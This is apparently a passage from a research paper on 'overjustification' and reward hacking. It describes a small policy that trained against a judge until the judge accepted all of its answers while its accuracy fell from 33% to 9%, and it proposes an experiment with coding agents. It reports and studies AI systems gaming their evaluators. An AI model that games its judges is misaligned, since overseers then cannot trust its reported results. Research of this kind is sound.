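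Wen and colleagues' human results give no clear sign of overjustification. By the calculation above, underestimation rose by about 5 points in one setting and barely changed in the other two. Other studies use measures that can't separate overestimation from underestimation. For example, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) identifies reward hacking by a fall in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. That correlation falls whether the judge accepts more wrong answers or rejects more right ones.

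Wang's half-billion-parameter policy does meet the formal definition after training with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The acceptance threshold was set so that the judge initially rejected a fifth of correct answers, which puts Ē⁻ at about 7 points before training. After training, the judge accepted everything, so Ē⁻ fell to zero, while accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. But the policy did not give up accuracy to make its good work easier to see. It produced little good work that the judge could have underrated, and overestimation rose by about 49 points, far more than underestimation fell. As with the agent that skips NumPy, this difference shows that the behavior is inflation.

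The conditions in which display should be rewarded are easy to create. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an attempt to improve a visual success detector by rewriting its instructions. With the new instructions, the detector accepted none of the failures in recorded demonstrations, down from 26.1%, but it recognised only 68.8% of the successes. A robot trained on this stricter detector might learn to spend time making its successes obvious to the camera. The figures come from fixed recordings, so they can't show whether this would happen.

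To test for overjustification, an experimenter could let coding agents divide their time between doing the work and preparing reports and demonstrations. One group would train on judgments from evaluators who saw only the reports, and another on judgments from evaluators who also saw the results of hidden tests. The first group would show overjustification if it spent more time on reports and demonstrations, produced worse work and had fewer of its good results rejected than the second group. If both groups wrote equally long reports, a preference for length would be the better explanation. The experimenter would also have to check whether the agents' extra testing caught real mistakes, because if it did, some of what looked like display would be part of doing the job well.
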